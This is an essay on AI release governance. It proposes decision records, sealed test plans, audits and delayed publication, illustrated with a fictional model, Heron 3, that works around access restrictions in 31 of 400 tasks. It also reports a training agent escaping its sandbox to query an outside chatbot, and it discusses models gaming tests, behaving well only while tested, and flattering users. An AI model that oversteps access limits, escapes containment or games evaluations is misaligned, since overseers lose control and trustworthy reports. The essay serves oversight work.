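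A record needs both the decision rule and the result that would have led to another choice, although the two overlap. A rule usually covers one test. The whole decision also depends on other tests, expert opinion and commercial plans, and the person weighing them can't always reduce them to a number. That person can still write, on the day of the decision, "I would have delayed the launch if the outside testers had got past the filters." If they can't think of any such result, the testing had no value for this decision.

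Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, has a section headed "Observations that could change our risk assessment". More developers should include such a section. But a company can raise its risk estimate and launch anyway, so a decision record would also have to connect each observation to an action.

The public list needs a clear rule for which models to include, because developers discard checkpoints all the time and listing thousands of them wouldn't help readers. A developer could add each model when its pre-release review begins and fill in the outcome later. Under that rule, GPT-6.1 Astra would have been on OpenAI's list before anyone knew the company would cancel it.

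### One test result, written up twice

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, is about to launch a model called Heron 3, which does office work for customers. In one test, Heron 3 works around an access restriction in 31 of 400 tasks. A typical system card might report this as follows:

> We tested whether Heron 3 respects access restrictions in simulated office work. It worked around a restriction in 7.75% of tasks, compared with 3% for Heron 2. Absolute rates remain low, and most cases were minor. We have added safeguards and will continue to monitor this behaviour. Taking these and other results into account, we judged that Heron 3 was ready for its first customers.

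Everything in the paragraph could be true. A reader learns that the behaviour more than doubled, which is useful, but can't tell whether Larkfield did anything it hadn't already planned to do. The decision record for the same result might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Plan | Deposited on 2 February: 400 simulated tasks, each with one access restriction. A January checkpoint had worked around 36 of 400. |
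| Decision rule | Up to 16 workarounds: general release on 3 March. From 17 to 40: vetted customers only. From 41: no release outside the company. |
| Version tested | Checkpoint 0211, with the safeguards planned for launch |
| First result | 34 workarounds on 18 February. The next day, graders removed three cases in which the model had asked for permission, leaving 31. |
| Options | General release with a warning; release to 40 vetted customers; a delay for retraining |
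| Decision-maker | R. Lindqvist, chief operating officer, on 20 February |
| Dissent and reply | Two of seven safety reviewers wanted a delay, because a sample of 400 leaves room for a true rate of nearly 11%. Lindqvist replied that vetted customers would have to approve every change of permissions. |
| What changed | Larkfield moved general release from 3 March to 21 April at the earliest, after a retest on new tasks. |
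| What would have led to another choice | 16 or fewer workarounds, for general release on 3 March. For no release at all, 41 or more, or one case that exposed another customer's data. |

The record shows that Larkfield lost seven weeks of general sales because of the result, and that a score of 16 would have prevented this. It also shows that the regrading made no difference, because 34 and 31 lead to the same action. If the graders had cut the count from 18 to 15, the three removed cases would deserve a much closer look.

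The record also lets readers raise two criticisms that they couldn't have raised from the card paragraph. Larkfield set its limit for stopping the release at 41 after a January checkpoint had scored 36, so it may have chosen a limit that it expected the model to stay under. The two reviewers also make a good statistical point, since 41 out of 400 is about 10% and the true rate could be higher. Lindqvist's reply addresses the harm to customers but not this uncertainty.

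One such record doesn't prove that Lindqvist would have obeyed the rule at 41. Outsiders would learn more from a series of records, especially if some ended in a refusal.

### How outsiders could trust the dates

Larkfield could have written the whole page in April and put February dates on it. It could prevent this suspicion with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even a comma gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string or create another file that produces the same string.

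Larkfield could therefore post the hash of its test plan on 2 February and keep the plan secret. When it published the plan in April, anyone could run the program on it and check that the strings matched. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same technique for AI training data, with developers hashing or digitally signing a dataset at several points in its history so that auditors can check that nobody has tampered with it.

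Posting a hash has three weaknesses. If the only unknown in a short plan is the limit, an outsider could hash a version with every limit from 1 to 400 and see which one matches. Larkfield should therefore add a long random number to the file before hashing it. A hash also doesn't reveal how many plans a company wrote. Larkfield could post five hashes for five plans with different limits, and later publish only the plan that Heron 3 had satisfied. It could also withhold the plan if the result was embarrassing.

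Depositing a sealed plan with an independent body would solve most of this. The body would accept one plan per model, date it and add a numbered entry to a public list. It would date any amendments separately. If an entry still had no outcome a year later, journalists could ask what had happened to the model.

### How outsiders could trust that nothing is missing

A developer could still leave a model off the list, and only someone with access to the company's internal documents could discover this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes outside audits that would cover a company's safety decisions as well as its models. Auditors would see governance records, interview staff and learn how the company had allocated its computing power. An auditor who found a very large training run with no matching entry on the list would know to ask about it.

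Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. They describe the first as the peak of current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The second level gives auditors more internal access and relies less on the company's own statements. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. For the next few years, then, an audit is more likely to catch a careless omission than deliberate concealment.

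They would also have each finding reported with the conditions under which it holds, so that it lapses when those conditions change. Companies could correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full text, and the public could get a summary or a redacted version.

Readers of a redacted document can't tell whether the missing text was dangerous or just embarrassing. Anthropic addresses this in its April risk report by explaining that it removed text that would make misuse easier, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify doing so. Footnotes mark some of the places where it removed text to protect intellectual property. An internal Stress-Testing Team and Anthropic's technical staff could read the missing passages, and the company said it would show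 them to some outside reviewers. It asks all these reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

This is one of the better practices in the industry, and a developer could apply it to a decision record without much trouble. A company is less likely to write something false when hundreds of its engineers can read the full text. But those engineers work for the company, and commercial sensitivity could justify withholding the reasons for almost any launch from the public. The reviewers' comments help the public only if the reviewers can publish them, including the unfavourable ones.

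OpenAI has started to let outsiders work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, names four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will spend six weeks examining the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking at training, testing and internal use.

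Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to let the group publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on 4 December that, by Apollo's account, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly so far that Apollo couldn't tell whether the models can act against users. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of groups but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman pledged in September. An auditor of decision records would need the same right to discuss restrictions publicly, because otherwise readers could mistake a restricted audit for one that found no problems.

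The pilots mainly concern how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice if they misbehaved, rather than what executives do with the findings. Before the pilot began, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in decisions. The evaluators could check how much weight their findings carry if OpenAI showed them the record of each release meeting.

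### Safety cases and OpenAI's stage reviews

In other industries, a company must write a safety case before it may operate something dangerous. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised, defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe" for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk. No system is free of risk, so under either definition somebody still has to decide how much is acceptable.

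In September, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" for its training runs. It doubted that it could make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. That is honest, but it means OpenAI's early safety cases may be little more than well-organised memos.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, is more concrete. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, describes the reviews. Before staff can use a model outside its sealed research environment, OpenAI tests how well it behaves and how easily people can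 monitor it. Some of these tests replay records of real coding work inside the company. Before general release, OpenAI runs more tests and reviews the alarms that its monitors raised while staff were using the model. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop the training or not release the model.

Early reviews make it easier for a finding to matter. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Failing an early review is also less disruptive, since the company hasn't yet promised customers anything.

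OpenAI documented one interruption of training well. On 20 September, an agent in a training exercise found a gap in the sealed environment and sent questions to a chatbot on the internet. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI reported that its monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began checking it three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after about two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. This account includes the finding, the times and the change of plan. It would be a decent decision record if it also named whoever ordered the halt and gave the alternatives they rejected.

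The public gets less detail than this about an ordinary release. At launch, OpenAI publishes the system card with its test results. The GPT-6.2 card included a change log, a section on internal deployment and an assessment against the company's thresholds. OpenAI also discloses some incidents. Any employee can propose one for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. The stage reviews and the group's advice stay inside the company, except for any reasoning OpenAI chooses to include in the card.

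Within OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group may check the decision at each stage, but apparently doesn't have to. The company's legal framework covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", and then for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The reviews would still need a standard written beforehand.

### The Nimrod's safety case

A safety case can fail even when a company writes it before the danger appears. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before, working with a team at the Ministry of Defence and an independent adviser, QinetiQ.

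Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official Nimrod Review (2009), found that the safety case should have identified the probable cause of the fire, which was that fuel could reach a very hot pipe. The people who wrote and approved the document assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for more than 30 years, and they treated the work as paperwork to confirm this. The document was approved even though BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

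The Nimrod safety case would worry anyone who expects safety cases to settle the matter for AI. The people who wrote it had reached a conclusion before they looked at the evidence, and the independent adviser didn't stop them. An AI developer's staff may also have reached a conclusion by the release review, since they have often been using the model for weeks without a disaster.

Developers also make the Nimrod team's argument explicitly. In its April risk report, Anthropic argues that if earlier Claude models had been pursuing dangerous goals, it would have expected to see warning signs by now, and it cites this experience as evidence about Mythos Preview. This is reasonable evidence, as 30 years of safe flying was. Anthropic handled it more carefully than the Nimrod team did, giving the argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a bigger jump in ability than previous models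 were, and admitting that its checks had missed some faulty training exercises. It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security that it thought would be unacceptable for a more capable model.

A decision record has some protection against the assumption that a system is "safe anyway", because it has to include the options, the dissent and the result that would have changed the decision. A safety case only has to support one conclusion. A developer could add a count of unresolved hazards to the record, and could pay a separate team to write the best case against release. But people can fill in a decision record as thoughtlessly as they can write a safety case. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short and easy to understand, and suggested renaming them "risk cases" so that people writing them would start by looking for danger.

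### Objections to keeping such records

Companies worry that if a reviewer writes "I think this will hurt somebody" and they launch anyway, a plaintiff's lawyer will read that sentence to a jury. Reviewers would then probably raise such objections by phone instead of in writing, which would leave the company with a worse record than it has now.

This is a serious drawback that no format removes completely. A company could leave names out of the public version and show them only to auditors. Legislators could also limit how lawyers may use the records, as American law does by keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of civil suits for damages. But overly broad protection would let a company shield a reckless decision by documenting it. A good record can also help a company in court by showing that it took the danger seriously and had reasons for going ahead.

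Fixed rules can be gamed. If Larkfield's engineers know that 16 workarounds is the limit, they can train the model on tasks that resemble the test until it scores 15, without making it much safer in real offices. A capable model that learned the limit might also behave well just long enough to pass. A sealed plan helps because the safety team can keep the limit and the tasks from the engineers and out of the training data. Brundage and colleagues would go further and let auditors choose their own measures. The developer should also be free to depart from a rule that turns out to be foolish, provided it records the departure and the reason.

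A stricter rule might also lead developers to avoid looking for problems. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, warns that if auditors can halt a company over its safety arguments, the company will have less reason to run its models on tasks where they might misbehave, for example by hacking tests. Larkfield could counter this by writing in its plan that a missing result counts as a failed one, but that would work only for the tests on the list, not for tests that nobody proposed.

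Westover's deeper objection is that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so the judgments will be unprincipled, and commercial pressure will push them towards approval. Companies would then carry on much as before with "a stamp of approval". He would prefer direct limits on the pace of AI research while people develop a proper science of risk assessment.

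He is probably right about the state of the science, and a decision record can't supply the missing tests. But a decision record has a more modest purpose than a safety case. Larkfield's page shows what the company knew, what it had said it would do and what it did, but it isn't an argument that Heron 3 is safe. If the decision rested on one executive's hunch, a complete record would show that too, which would give Westover's side some evidence. The danger is that customers will mistake a tidy record for proof that the model is safe.

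Some details could help attackers, such as the steps by which a model broke into a browser or the prompts that got past a filter, but a decision record rarely needs them. It needs the limit, the score and the action taken, most of which are harmless to publish. If a result reveals a weakness, the developer can withhold it until engineers have fixed the weakness.

The page for Heron 3 would take perhaps a day to write if people made notes as they went. Agreeing on the rule beforehand would take longer, because the safety and sales staff would have to argue about the limit in January. They would otherwise spend much of that time on the same argument in February, with a launch date approaching. Small updates could have a shorter form but shouldn't be exempt, since OpenAI had expected only subtle changes from the GPT-4o update that flattered its users.

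### What to publish at launch and what to hold back

Many of these objections apply only to immediate publication. A developer could keep the full record confidential at first and still give outsiders good reason to trust it.

At launch, the public version could give the decision rule, the scores used, the decision-maker's job title, what changed, and whether anyone on the safety team opposed the release. Larkfield could fit most of this into two sentences of its card: "We had planned a general release on 3 March if the model worked around no more than 16 restrictions in 400 tasks. It worked around 31, so we limited the release to vetted customers, although two of our seven safety reviewers wanted a longer delay."

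Auditors and any regulator would get the unredacted record, including names, internal messages and test details, by launch, while they may still be able to get a bad decision reversed. A few details, such as working instructions for an attack, might stay confidential permanently, with a note of what kind of material is missing and who has seen it.

Most of the rest could be published after a fixed delay, perhaps when the developer withdraws the model or a year after release, whichever is sooner. Competitors would learn little from it by then, and the delay would give reviewers less to fear from writing frankly. The independent body that holds the deposit should publish the file on the agreed date unless an outside reviewer finds that it is still dangerous. If publication required the developer's consent, the records that people most want to see would be the most likely to stay sealed.
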